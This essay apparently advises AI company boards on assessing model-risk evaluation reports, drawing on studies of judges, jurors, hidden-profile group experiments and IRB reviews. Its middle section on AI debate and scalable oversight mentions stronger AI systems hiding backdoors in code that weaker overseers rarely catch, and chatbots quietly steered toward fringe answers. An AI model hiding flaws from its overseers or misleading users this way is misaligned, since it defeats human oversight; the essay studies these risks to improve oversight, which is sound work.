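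Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges for *Asking the gatekeepers* (2001). The great majority supported their role as gatekeepers, but only 5 percent showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and 4 percent of error rates. They gave more weight to general acceptance, which a judge can assess without following the science. The survey is 25 years old, and it probably slightly understates judges' understanding, since someone who can't explain a concept clearly may still use it sensibly in a case. Still, a board that relies on its lawyer to ask about false negatives should first check that the lawyer understands the term.

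In *Up to the courts*, Skene (2018) quotes a judge who asked an expert for the error rate of his method. The expert said it was zero. When the judge asked how that was possible, the expert said that every defendant he had testified about had been convicted. The judge didn't need scientific training to see the problem with this answer. But a director might not notice the same mistake if a tester argued that the company's evaluations had never missed a dangerous capability because none of its released models had caused a disaster.

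Judges seem to have become stricter after *Daubert*. *The Gatekeeper's Toolbox* describes Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill's study of published opinions. The likelihood that a case raised an expert's reliability as an issue rose from 68–71 percent in the four years before the decision to 76–89 percent in the four years after it. Judges also became more likely to find experts unreliable. These figures don't show whether judges were rejecting the right experts.

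To test whether people can judge claims outside their field, researchers need evidence with a known flaw. In *The Effects of Peer Review and Evidence Quality on Judge Evaluations of Psychological Science*, Margaret Bull Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) gave 144 Florida judges a description of a sexual harassment case in which an expert wanted to present a study. Some judges read about a sound study, and others read about one that lacked a control group, contained a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result) or used an assistant who knew what the researchers hoped to find. The flaws did not reliably affect whether the judges would admit the evidence. Judges with some scientific training appeared to be more sensitive to the flaws, but the training was not assigned at random, so judges who were already good at science may have sought it out.

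Jurors did slightly better. McAuliff, Kovera and Gabriel Nunez (2009) tested 248 people eligible for jury service in *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?* Participants rated a study without a control group lower than a sound one, but did not mark down a confounded study or one with a biased assistant.

An uplift trial could have any of these flaws. A director would probably ask how the novices without the model did, but might not ask whether the novices with the model also had more laboratory time, or whether the graders knew who had used it.

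The legal system relies on cross-examination and opposing experts to expose such problems. *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, by Lora Levett and Kovera (2008), casts doubt on the value of opposing experts. Mock jurors read a trial in which the defence expert's research was either sound or flawed. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the defence expert's methods directly. The opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general but no better at distinguishing sound from flawed research. Cross-examination did better in *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015), by Jacqueline Austin and Kovera. A lawyer who understood the science helped jurors take a missing control group into account by asking about it. Jurors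 in the earlier study had noticed this flaw without help, so it may be the easiest one to teach.

If a board reacted to a critic as Levett and Kovera's jurors did, it would become more cautious without becoming more accurate. It would delay more models, both dangerous and safe. Some people would welcome the extra caution, but the company could get it for less money by tightening its threshold. A critic is worth the expense only if directors object more often to weak reports than to strong ones.

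### Two AI systems arguing

AI researchers have tried to help judges by giving them two opposing advisers. In a typical debate experiment, the judge has to answer a question about a story she can't read. Two debaters who have read it argue for different answers, and she chooses between them. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which she questions a single adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer.

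In the first experiments, short debates did not help judges (Alicia Parrish and colleagues, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022). Longer exchanges worked better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used human debaters and found that judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy. Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after these debates, compared with 60 percent without help.

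Those 2024 models were far weaker than today's. The stories also suited debate, because the debaters could quote a passage and the judge could see whether the quotation was genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, covered a wider range of tasks with AI judges. Debate beat consultancy on all of them, but it consistently beat letting the judge answer alone only where the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results were mixed on other tasks, including some in mathematics and science.

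A board lacks information that the testers have, so it is closer to the favourable case. But questions about a story can be answered from its text, while no passage in an evaluation log proves that a model is harmless. A debater could quote a successful attack, and the directors could check the quotation. If a debater thought the testers had overlooked a better prompting method, they would have nothing to quote unless somebody had tried it.

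In the 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested a harder condition by asking people to judge claims about COVID-19 on which many already had strong opinions. Debate improved accuracy by about 10 percent overall compared with a single AI adviser. People with mainstream beliefs gained more than sceptics did, so debate might also help some directors more than others when they start with firm views about AI risk.

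The other study, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, was less encouraging. Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how well weaker AI systems could oversee stronger ones in several games. They considered a gap of 400 Elo points, at which the better of two chess players would expect to score about 91 percent. The overseer succeeded 51.7 percent of the time in debate, but only 10 percent of the time when it had to catch a backdoor hidden in code. The games differ in many ways, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that success at judging arguments is weak evidence that an overseer can find something a more capable system has hidden.

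### One assistant and an impossible result

Most directors who want AI help will probably ask a single assistant, and this can be useful. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in written summaries when a model suggested criticisms. But these people could check each suggestion against the original text. A director who receives ten criticisms of a virology test may be unable to tell which of them matter.

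An assistant can also miss the flaw. Collins and colleagues told a range of language models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10, and asked them to write up the discovery for a physics journal. Only one or two of the models noticed that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and none noticed that the signal's frequency would be too low for LIGO to detect.

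The test was rather unfair to the models, since the request assumed the discovery was real and asked them to write a paper about it, not check it. Newer models might well catch both errors. But a director could easily make the same kind of request. If she asks an assistant to summarise a risk report, she has told it to accept the report, and it may give her a clear summary of a bad test. She would do better to ask what would have to be true for the conclusion to be wrong, and to ask a second assistant from another company the same question.

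Collins and colleagues also showed that misleading an assistant's users takes little work. Choosing the papers for the altered chatbots, which gave fluent answers based on fringe physics, took about ten hours per subject, and nobody had to retrain the model. A new user would have seen no sign of the change. The researchers did not test whether laypeople would have believed the answers.

### How a board's position differs

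Directors have some advantages over the people in these experiments. A mock juror reads a shortened trial once and gives a verdict, while a director can send a report back with questions and wait for answers, unless the release date is too close. She may also see several reports from the same testers over a few years and learn where earlier ones went wrong. Participants usually get no such feedback.

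A director's incentives are mixed. Mock jurors lose nothing by being wrong, so some may not have read carefully, and a director with her reputation at stake might do better. But she also has duties to a company that wants to release its model. Trial judges gain nothing when either side wins, yet those in Kovera and McAuliff's experiment still missed the flaws, so independence alone will not make a board good at assessing evidence.

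The biggest difference is probably that a lawsuit has an opposing side, which pays a lawyer and often an expert to find flaws in the evidence. Dixon and Gill thought that stricter standards after *Daubert* had encouraged parties to challenge each other's experts more often. On a board, nobody has the job of challenging the evidence unless the company assigns it. Austin and Kovera's result suggests giving it to someone who understands the methods and can ask the testers specific questions in front of the directors. Levett and Kovera's result suggests that a second expert who merely disagrees could leave the directors distrusting both.

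The company could also borrow from the debate experiments and let both sides quote from the full evaluation logs, using software that verifies each quotation and shows the lines around it. Directors would get some of the access that testers have without having to read thousands of pages, though they still would not see runs that the testers never logged.

A simple experiment could test whether any of this works for directors. A company would take old evaluation reports, plant a flaw in half of them, and ask directors to assess them with and without a critic. It would have to count false alarms on the sound reports as well as flaws caught, since a critic who made directors reject everything would otherwise seem effective. One board has too few members for a reliable answer, so several companies would need to use the same reports and pool their results.

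## Experiments on groups with divided knowledge

Directors who miss a flaw individually might still catch it together, because each may know something the others don't. Psychologists have tested this for four decades, mostly by giving small groups of strangers a problem and dividing the relevant facts among them. The groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and often choose the wrong answer.

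### Three harmless facts

Suppose a safety committee consists of a lawyer, a retired general and a machine-learning professor. All three have read in the company's summary that a model tried ten times to take over a simulated network and failed every time. Each also knows one more fact. The general heard from a tester that every run stopped after three hours. The professor remembers that the last model to take over this network needed about eight hours. The lawyer noticed in a contract that the company had cancelled a longer follow-up test.

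Each fact sounds harmless, and even two of them can be explained innocently. For example, short runs matter less if a longer test is coming. With all three, the committee would see that the model probably never had enough time and that nobody plans to give it more, so the reassuring result could easily be a false negative. But if the members discuss only the summary, they will probably accept the result.

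A hidden profile is a group task in which members can find the right answer only by sharing facts that each holds alone. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. When every member read everything, 83 percent of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each member saw all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, although the group together had all eight. Only 18 percent of these groups chose A, even though the researchers had warned them that other members might have different information.

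Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024), they found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than fully informed groups. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that decision quality correlated at 0.56 with how many of their unique facts the groups mentioned, but at only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on those facts. A committee should therefore try to get every fact mentioned at least once, though the correlations may arise because better groups simply share more.

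Hidden profiles are designed to be hard. If each member had seen a fair sample of the candidates' good and bad points, most would have preferred A from the start. Results also vary between tasks, and 23 of the 44 groups that Sharika and colleagues analysed found the right answer. *Process gains in group decision making* reports that groups did better than their average member, though worse than they could have done with the facts they had.

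A company's directors may all know only what is in the summary, so they may have no hidden profile to solve. Testers, engineers and contractors are more likely to hold the scattered facts. Better discussion among the directors would then achieve little unless some of those people took part.

### Why private facts have so little effect

In *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) explain these failures by how groups discuss, negotiate and evaluate. Discussion favours shared facts partly because more people can bring them up. If each member has a probability *p* of mentioning any fact he knows, the chance that somebody mentions a fact known to *n* members is

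1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.3, the committee of three has a 66 percent chance of hearing a given fact from the summary and a 30 percent chance of hearing the fact that only the general knows. If the members act independently, all three private facts will come up in only 3 percent of meetings. Even with *p* = 0.7, all three would come up in about a third of meetings.

Members also repeat shared facts. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* argues that people fail to correct for repetition, so if three directors each mention the ten failed runs, others may count this as three pieces of evidence.

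Many groups start negotiating before they have exchanged their facts. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, when three of the four members initially favoured the same candidate, the group chose that candidate in 24 of 25 cases. In a 2010 experiment reviewed by Nicholson and colleagues, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt told some participants what their fellow group members supposedly preferred and told others nothing. Twenty-eight percent of those who heard the invented preferences found the best option, compared with 61 percent of the rest.

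People also undervalue facts that count against their preferred answer, even after hearing them. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants read some of the facts and then the record of a discussion that included all the facts. They had no group to persuade or please, but they still hardly ever found the right answer. They tended to judge new facts by whether those facts supported the answer they first preferred. A fact that only one person knows has a further disadvantage, because people find information more persuasive when someone else confirms it.

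In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 281 groups of five choose a host city for an imaginary sporting event. Among groups without help, 60 percent would have chosen the best city if they had counted the good and bad points their members had mentioned, but only 31 percent chose it.

Group members can reasonably give less weight to a fact that nobody else can confirm. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups usually chose badly even though participants had a financial incentive to choose well. The paper attributes much of the problem to memory, since members can correct each other's mistakes about shared facts but not about private ones. But Alsobay and colleagues' participants could see their facts on screen throughout, so memory can't explain everything. The general would still do better to bring a log showing the three-hour limit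 than to rely on her memory of a conversation.

### Status, confidence and the order of speaking

When facts conflict, group members often judge the speakers. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets to find what determines how far people follow advice. Only signs of the adviser's quality made an independent difference, and relying on them is sensible only if they are accurate.

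People may also gain standing by agreeing with others. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants exchanged information with an invented partner and thought him more competent when he mentioned facts that supported their preference. If the other directors favour release, the general may therefore lose standing by mentioning the three-hour limit. A lay member who already has less standing might say nothing, as community members of IRBs often do.

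Groups can weigh opinions by confidence instead, which works well only among people of similar ability. Bahador Bahrami and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally Interacting Minds*, asked pairs to decide which of two brief displays contained a faint target. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how sensitive each person is to the difference, their results fitted a simple formula for the pair:

*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

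Two equally good observers do about 41 percent better together than alone, but if one person's sensitivity is less than about 41 percent of the other's, the better observer should decide alone. Both figures come from a formula that assumes the two take each other's confidence at face value, which gives the weaker observer too much influence. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* also reports losses in pairs of unequal ability. A virologist and a lawyer discussing a virology test are probably at least as unequal, and the lawyer may not know how unreliable her confidence is.

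Early speakers can start an information cascade, in which later speakers follow earlier opinions and disregard their own evidence. *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, 1997) describes an experiment that produced such cascades. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from one of two urns, then guessed aloud which urn it came from. Students who had heard several matching guesses often repeated them regardless of the ball they had seen, and sometimes the early guesses were wrong.

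Each of the five members of the voting model is right 65 percent of the time alone. If they write down their views separately, they all agree in only 12 percent of cases, but their unanimous verdicts are right 96 percent of the time. They could instead speak in turn, giving every earlier opinion as much weight as their own evidence and keeping to their own view when the two sides balance. If the first two agree, everyone else follows. Overall, the board is now unanimous more than half the time, but its unanimous verdicts are right only 78 percent of the time. The majority is almost as accurate as before, at 75 percent instead of 76. The main harm is that the directors, and anyone who reads the minutes, will trust a unanimous verdict too much.

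Discussion can also strengthen whatever view a group started with, which psychologists call group polarisation. In the groups where Stasser and Titus had distributed the facts to favour Candidate B, support for him rose from 61 percent before discussion to 75 percent afterwards. Among fully informed participants, support for Candidate A rose from 67 to 85 percent. Since discussion strengthened both the right and the wrong preference, directors who leave a meeting more convinced than when they arrived may have learned nothing new about the model.

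### What improves a discussion

Several experiments measured how often people found the best answer with and without a change to the discussion. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three each chose a job candidate by online chat. Some groups had an AI facilitator that did not know the answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. The tasks in the table differed in difficulty, so figures are comparable only within a row.

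| Change | Without it | With it | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads all the facts beforehand | 18% | 83% | Stasser and Titus |
| People don't learn what the others prefer | 28% | 61% | Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt |
| Groups exchange facts before preferences | 7% | 40% | Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt |
| An AI facilitator joins a group of three | 33% | 57% | Córdova and colleagues |
| An AI facilitator joins a group of five | 31% | 23% | Alsobay and colleagues |
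| A human facilitator joins a group of five | 31% | 30% | Alsobay and colleagues |
| A group of five sees one reminder to share facts | 31% | 21% | Alsobay and colleagues |

Giving everyone the facts worked best, but directors can't read every evaluation log. A company could ask everyone who worked on a test to write down anything important that the summary omits, and send the unedited list to the whole committee. The general's, professor's and lawyer's facts would then all be in one document before anyone argued for a decision.

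Having members write down their judgments before discussion prevents cascades, but it doesn't bring out facts that only some members know. Stasser and Titus's participants all recorded a private preference first, and most of their groups still failed. If members read their judgments aloud at the start, they may begin negotiating even sooner. The chair could collect the judgments without reading them, go through the facts with the group, and only then compare opinions.

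Chairs should probably give their own view last. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's results support this indirectly, since they concern everyone's preferences, not just the leader's. In *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Matie Flowers found that groups whose leaders encouraged open discussion used more of the available facts and proposed more solutions. She didn't separately measure the effect of the leader speaking last.

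It also helps if everyone knows who is expert in what. Nicholson and colleagues cite a 1995 experiment by Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum, in which making this clear improved the exchange of information and the decisions. A chair could introduce the professor as someone who has followed this network test for years and ask him directly how long earlier models took.

Genuine disagreement is more useful than assigned disagreement, but it is not always enough. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members disagreed at the outset made better decisions than groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference. Disagreement helped even if nobody favoured the right option, and helped more if somebody did. Stasser and Titus had expected a similar benefit when they split support between the two weaker candidates,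 but only 12 percent of those groups chose A, the strongest candidate.

Experiments that assigned people to argue a position had mixed results. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues told each group member to argue for a different option. The groups discussed more facts but did not make better decisions. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, by Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. A committee would probably gain more by inviting a tester who doubts a finding than by telling a director to pretend to doubt it.

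Córdova and colleagues' AI facilitator did better than Alsobay and colleagues', perhaps because it had an easier problem. In Córdova and colleagues' task, each group member had information favouring a different candidate, and the instructions defined the best candidate as the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. In Alsobay and colleagues' task, everyone's information favoured the same wrong city, much as a reassuring summary would favour releasing a model. Córdova and colleagues also counted a group as successful only if all its members voted for the right candidate. Their facilitator made unanimous votes much more common, so some groups may have improved because they agreed more, without having learned more. It was also newer and ran on a more capable model, which may have contributed.

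The AI facilitator in the five-person groups got people to share more. All members contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of groups with the facilitator, compared with 39 percent of groups without help. But the decisions didn't improve, so a company that judged its committee by how much everyone spoke could wrongly think that its meetings had improved.

The wording of the question may also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart had students discuss a murder mystery. Groups did better when they believed the clues were sufficient to identify the culprit than when they thought they had to judge from incomplete evidence. A committee can't honestly assume its evidence is sufficient to show that a model is safe, but it could ask a question with a definite answer, such as whether any run lasted as long as the last successful attack.

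Nicholson and colleagues tested another inexpensive method, asking groups to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and list possible reasons. Groups that did this shared more information and made better hiring decisions. Making groups answer to an outside audience is less promising, because an earlier experiment that the paper cites found no improvement from it.

### Panels of specialists

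Most of these participants were students or online volunteers, but professional training doesn't remove the preference for shared facts. In *Diagnosing Groups* (1996), James Larson and colleagues gave teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student two invented cases to diagnose. The teams mentioned shared facts earlier and more often than facts that only one member had. The residents, who led the teams, repeated more information than the others, and they repeated facts that had come from one person increasingly often as the discussion went on. A committee chair who did the same could keep the three-hour limit from being forgotten after a single mention.

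Specialists can disagree even when they all have the same documents. In *Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated NIH's review process and studied the ratings and written criticisms that 43 reviewers gave to 25 applications. They found essentially no agreement about the quality of a given application, and the outcome of a review depended more on who reviewed the application than on what it proposed.

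The applications had all eventually won funding, some after revision, so they were probably closer in quality than a normal batch. Reviewers might well have agreed about a hopeless application. The comparison with capability findings is still useful, because a committee will spend most of its time on models close to a threshold. If one virologist tells a board that a model offers no significant uplift, the directors should want to know whether a second virologist would agree.

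Discussion made the reviewers within each panel agree more, but a 2017 paper by Pier and colleagues on the same project found that different panels disagreed more about the applications after discussion than before it. An AI company whose committee reaches consensus therefore can't assume that another committee would reach the same conclusion from the same report. It could check by occasionally giving an old report to two separate panels.

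Panels that combine disciplines can also reach agreement by deferring to specialists. In *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied American panels that awarded fellowships and grants in the humanities and social sciences. Panellists usually deferred to whoever knew the applicant's discipline, and expected the same in return. This is often sensible, for a reason similar to the one for following a known expert in the voting model. But when a panel has only one specialist per field, nobody checks what each specialist says about it. It is also unclear who should defer to whom when a question spans two fields. Assessing an uplift trial requires both a virologist and someone who understands statistics, and each might assume that the other has checked whether the trial was large enough.

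### Strangers, colleagues and groupthink

Laboratory groups usually meet once, but directors may work together for years. The best-known warning about long-standing groups is groupthink, a term that the psychologist Irving Janis made famous in 1972. He argued that close-knit groups can want unanimity so much that they stop assessing alternatives realistically. His examples included the failed US invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs.

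Janis relied mainly on historical cases and chose several of them because they had ended badly. Such cases can't show how often equally close groups decide well. Experimental support is weak. Flowers found that open leadership improved discussions but that the closeness of the group made no difference. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller reviewed the research in *Beyond Fiasco* (1993) and concluded that it did not support the full theory. A company therefore has better evidence for worrying about early agreement or a chair who announces her view than about directors who like each other.

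Familiarity among members may even help. In Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale's *Group composition and decision making*, groups of three tried to identify the culprit in a crime. Groups of strangers did best when every member had all the clues. When the clues were divided, groups of acquaintances did better, as did groups of two acquaintances and one stranger. The strangers tended to combine their opinions, whereas the familiar groups pooled their information. This is encouraging for a board that adds one outsider, although the acquaintances in this short experiment had no careers at stake and no chief executive present.

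Members of laboratory groups also have little reason to keep facts from each other. Toma and Vasiljevic (2012), in *Motivated information processing in group decision making*, question the usual assumption that group members cooperate. An executive on a company's committee might stay silent about a cancelled test because mentioning it would delay his product, and better turn-taking wouldn't make him speak up. The experiments don't show whether committee members share more or less as they learn what happens to colleagues who raise awkward facts.

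Real committees have one clear advantage over the students choosing a president, who could not ask for more information about Candidate A. If a safety committee discovers the three-hour limit and has the power to delay the decision, it can ask the testers to run the attack again for ten hours instead of arguing about what the model might have done with more time.

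## Institutional review boards: repeated reviews, a fake protocol and recorded meetings

Members of institutional review boards (IRBs) judge real studies, unlike the students in most group experiments. Researchers have sent the same study to many boards, government investigators have submitted a fake one, and observers have recorded meetings. None of this work involved AI models, but IRB members, like a company's directors, have to judge documents from people who want their approval.

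### One study, many boards

A researcher who wants to study people sends an institutional review board (IRB) the study plan, called a protocol, and the consent form that participants will sign. To test how consistently boards judge protocols, Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges. Each protocol raised serious ethical problems, had a flawed scientific design and came with an incomplete consent form. Twenty-two boards took part. Their decisions varied, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The boards objected to the consent forms fairly consistently, but they cited different deficiencies. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* summarises Goldman and Katz's 1982 paper and several other early studies.

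The boards that agreed to take part presumably knew that somebody would compare their answers, so they were probably more careful than usual. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* (2011), a later review of 52 studies, also reports that boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for different and even conflicting revisions. A researcher running one study at two hospitals might be unable to satisfy both boards with the same plan.

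Some of this disagreement is legitimate. US boards mostly work from three ethical principles: respect for persons, beneficence (which includes avoiding needless harm) and justice. SACHRP (2023), a committee that advises the US health secretary on research protections, argues that these principles carry equal weight and sometimes conflict. Two boards may therefore justifiably reach different conclusions about the same protocol. They may also differ because one board knows something about its own patients, for instance that few of them read English well.

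This defence doesn't cover Goldman and Katz's result very well. If a study is too badly designed to answer its question, participants take a risk for nothing, and it is hard to see which principle would permit that. The chair of one of the 22 boards replied differently, saying that judging scientific design wasn't part of an IRB's job. Some boards may have approved the flawed designs because they thought checking them was somebody else's job. A company's committee could make the same mistake if its members assume that the internal advisory group has already checked the tests' quality.

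If two review boards disagree about whether a device has passed animal tests, one of them is wrong, but both may be reasonable if they agree on the facts and differ only on whether the risk is worth taking. An AI company that gave the same report to two committees should therefore collect their factual findings separately from their recommendations.

Agreement doesn't prove that boards are accurate, either. Suppose each board independently has a probability *p* of catching a particular flaw. The chance that two boards disagree about it is

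2*p*(1 − *p*)

The chance that two boards, reviewing independently, disagree about a flaw is 18 percent whether each board catches nine flaws in ten or one in ten. Only someone who knows whether the flaw is really there can tell these two cases apart.

Reviewing approved studies a second time can partly check the first judgment. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments sampled 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Two people rated the ethical concerns in each from 1 (none) to 5 (serious). About two-thirds of the protocols got a 1 or a 2, but 14 percent got a 4 or a 5, and all of those involved more than minimal risk. Some consent forms suggested that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was highly unlikely. The ratings were only another committee's opinion, but they suggest that some studies were approved despite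 serious problems, even in the consent forms, which boards pay most attention to.

### A company that didn't exist

In 2008 investigators from GAO, the audit office of Congress, invented a medical device company and a surgical product, then asked three boards for permission to test the product on people. Kutz (2009) described the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*. The product was supposed to help women heal after surgery, and it matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The investigators had no expertise in the subject and put the protocol together from public information on the internet. They left parts of it vague and forged a CV and a medical licence for their researcher.

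| | Board 1 | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Approved it 7–0 | Refused to approve it as submitted | Voted unanimously to reject it |
| View of the risk | "probably very safe" | Feared infection, possibly sepsis | "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" |
| What it asked for | A simpler consent form | Results of the animal tests | A diagram for recording incisions, and details of times and places |
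| Questioned the CV or licence | No | No | No |

The protocol falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale. Board 1 accepted this as proof that it didn't need to assess the risk any further, although a quick search of the FDA's online database would have shown no such clearance. The board also never saw the animal studies that the protocol mentioned. It did insist on a consent form that someone with a fifth-grade reading level could understand.

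The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* identifies Board 1 as Coast IRB and reports that the investigators modelled their product on a real one that the FDA withdrew after it harmed patients. The two boards that objected were therefore probably right about the danger as well as more careful.

Those two boards succeeded because they read closely enough to notice that the protocol referred to evidence it didn't contain, and they asked for it. But like Coast, they didn't check the facts, since all three accepted a forged licence. A director who reads a risk report as closely might notice that it mentions a longer test without giving the result, but she wouldn't discover that a result it did give was false.

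The investigators gave up on Boards 2 and 3 because they lacked the technical knowledge to invent convincing answers. An AI company's testers would have that knowledge and could answer detailed questions fluently if they wanted to mislead a committee, so the committee also needs to confirm some facts with people outside the testing team. A lawyer could do this without knowing any machine learning, for example by calling an outside evaluator to ask whether it ran the test and had the access described in the report.

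The investigators also created a fake review board with no medical expertise and advertised it under the slogan "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries. The investigators registered the board with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and then named it in an application for an assurance, a formal promise to follow the research rules. An organisation needs an assurance before it can receive federal research money. HHS approved the application, and the fake device company put the assurance number on its website.

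Representatives of one board that refused the protocol later said that this number had made the company seem credible. HHS officials said that they did not check whether the information in such applications was true. Three employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 applications a month. The board was therefore trusting HHS, which was trusting the company. HHS's research protection office later added a notice to its website that registration doesn't mean it has evaluated a board's competence. Directors could make the same mistake as the board if they felt reassured by an outside organisation's review of a model when that organisation had read only the company's own summary.

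Three boards are too few to show how common such failures are. Even if the investigators had picked the boards at random, one approval in three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 percent to 91 percent. They instead chose boards with light paperwork, which may have made approval more likely. But Coast was widely used. More than 70 assurances listed it, and it had approved trials for major drug companies. After the test it agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies, and it later closed.

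The investigators and the boards communicated only by email or fax. Kutz thought a telephone call, a meeting or a site visit would have exposed the investigators' ignorance. Directors have an advantage because they can talk to the testers and watch a test being run, although a meeting is much better at exposing an impostor than an expert's honest mistake.

### What boards leave undiscussed

An approval letter doesn't show what a board considered, so Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues recorded 20 board meetings at ten leading academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009 for *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (2012). The Common Rule is the federal regulations that list what a board must consider. The researchers read each application, noted which required subjects were relevant but not adequately covered, and then checked whether the board raised them.

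| Subject that needed discussion | Reviews in which it did | Reviews in which nobody raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Fair selection of participants | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Whether the benefits justify the risks | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Monitoring data for safety | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Reducing the risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
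| Informed consent | 104 | 2 (2%) |

The boards questioned the consent process or asked for changes to it in 88 percent of these 104 reviews, so general passivity doesn't explain the lack of discussion of other subjects. Members may have thought about those subjects before the meeting and seen no problem. The researchers also used their own judgment to decide which applications were inadequate. Still, members can't correct each other's views of a subject that nobody mentions.

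The figure for risks and benefits is the most worrying one for a company's board. The case for a mixed committee is strongest when the task is deciding how much risk is acceptable, yet IRBs said nothing about this in more than half of the reviews that required it. Members may have felt that voting for a study already implied that its risks were justified. After a long briefing on test results, a company's directors could easily also vote on a release without anyone having said what benefit would justify the remaining risk.

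In *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012), Charles Lidz, who led the study, calls the discussions thoughtful and serious but adds that "they just sometimes don't cover everything." The article also suggests that staff could check privacy protections against a list before the meeting, leaving the board more time for safety and risk. This seems sensible for an AI company too. Staff can confirm that a report includes the number of runs and whether the safeguards were on, so the directors don't have to use meeting time to find out.

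Laura Stark, a sociologist, also sat in on full board meetings, recorded most of them and interviewed most of the members. In *The Curious Case of IRB Voting*, a post for PRIMR, an association of people who work in research oversight, she reports that members justify their opinions in three ways, and that citing professional experience tends to persuade other members most. This gives a doctor or scientist an advantage over a lay member even on questions where medical training may help little, such as whether a payment would pressure poor people into taking part.

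Stark's book, *Behind Closed Doors* (2012), also describes how boards decide by local precedent. When members meet a difficult protocol, they try to treat it the way they treated a similar one. This makes a board consistent with itself, but a mistaken decision can become the rule for later protocols, and boards with different histories can disagree with each other for years.

Relying on precedent would be riskier for a committee that reviews AI models. Two surgical studies a year apart may be alike, but each new model is usually more capable than the last. If directors approve one model because it is only slightly more capable than its predecessor, and approve the next for the same reason, they could eventually release a model they would have refused if they had compared it with the first. Companies' fixed capability thresholds should guard against this, provided the committee judges each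 model against the thresholds rather than against its own last decision.

### Where lay members help

An IRB's nonscientific member and its non-affiliated member can be the same person. In *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012) studied what these community members contribute. The researchers recorded 17 meetings that community members attended and interviewed 15 of those members, along with 152 other members and staff.

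Boards usually assign each protocol to one or more members, who read it closely and present it to the rest. Community members rarely acted as the main reviewer and were hesitant to do so. As second or third reviewers, they took a less active part than other members in the same role. When they had no assigned role in a review, they contributed much more, and they talked more than other members about what the consent form disclosed. As reviewers, they paid particular attention to confidentiality.

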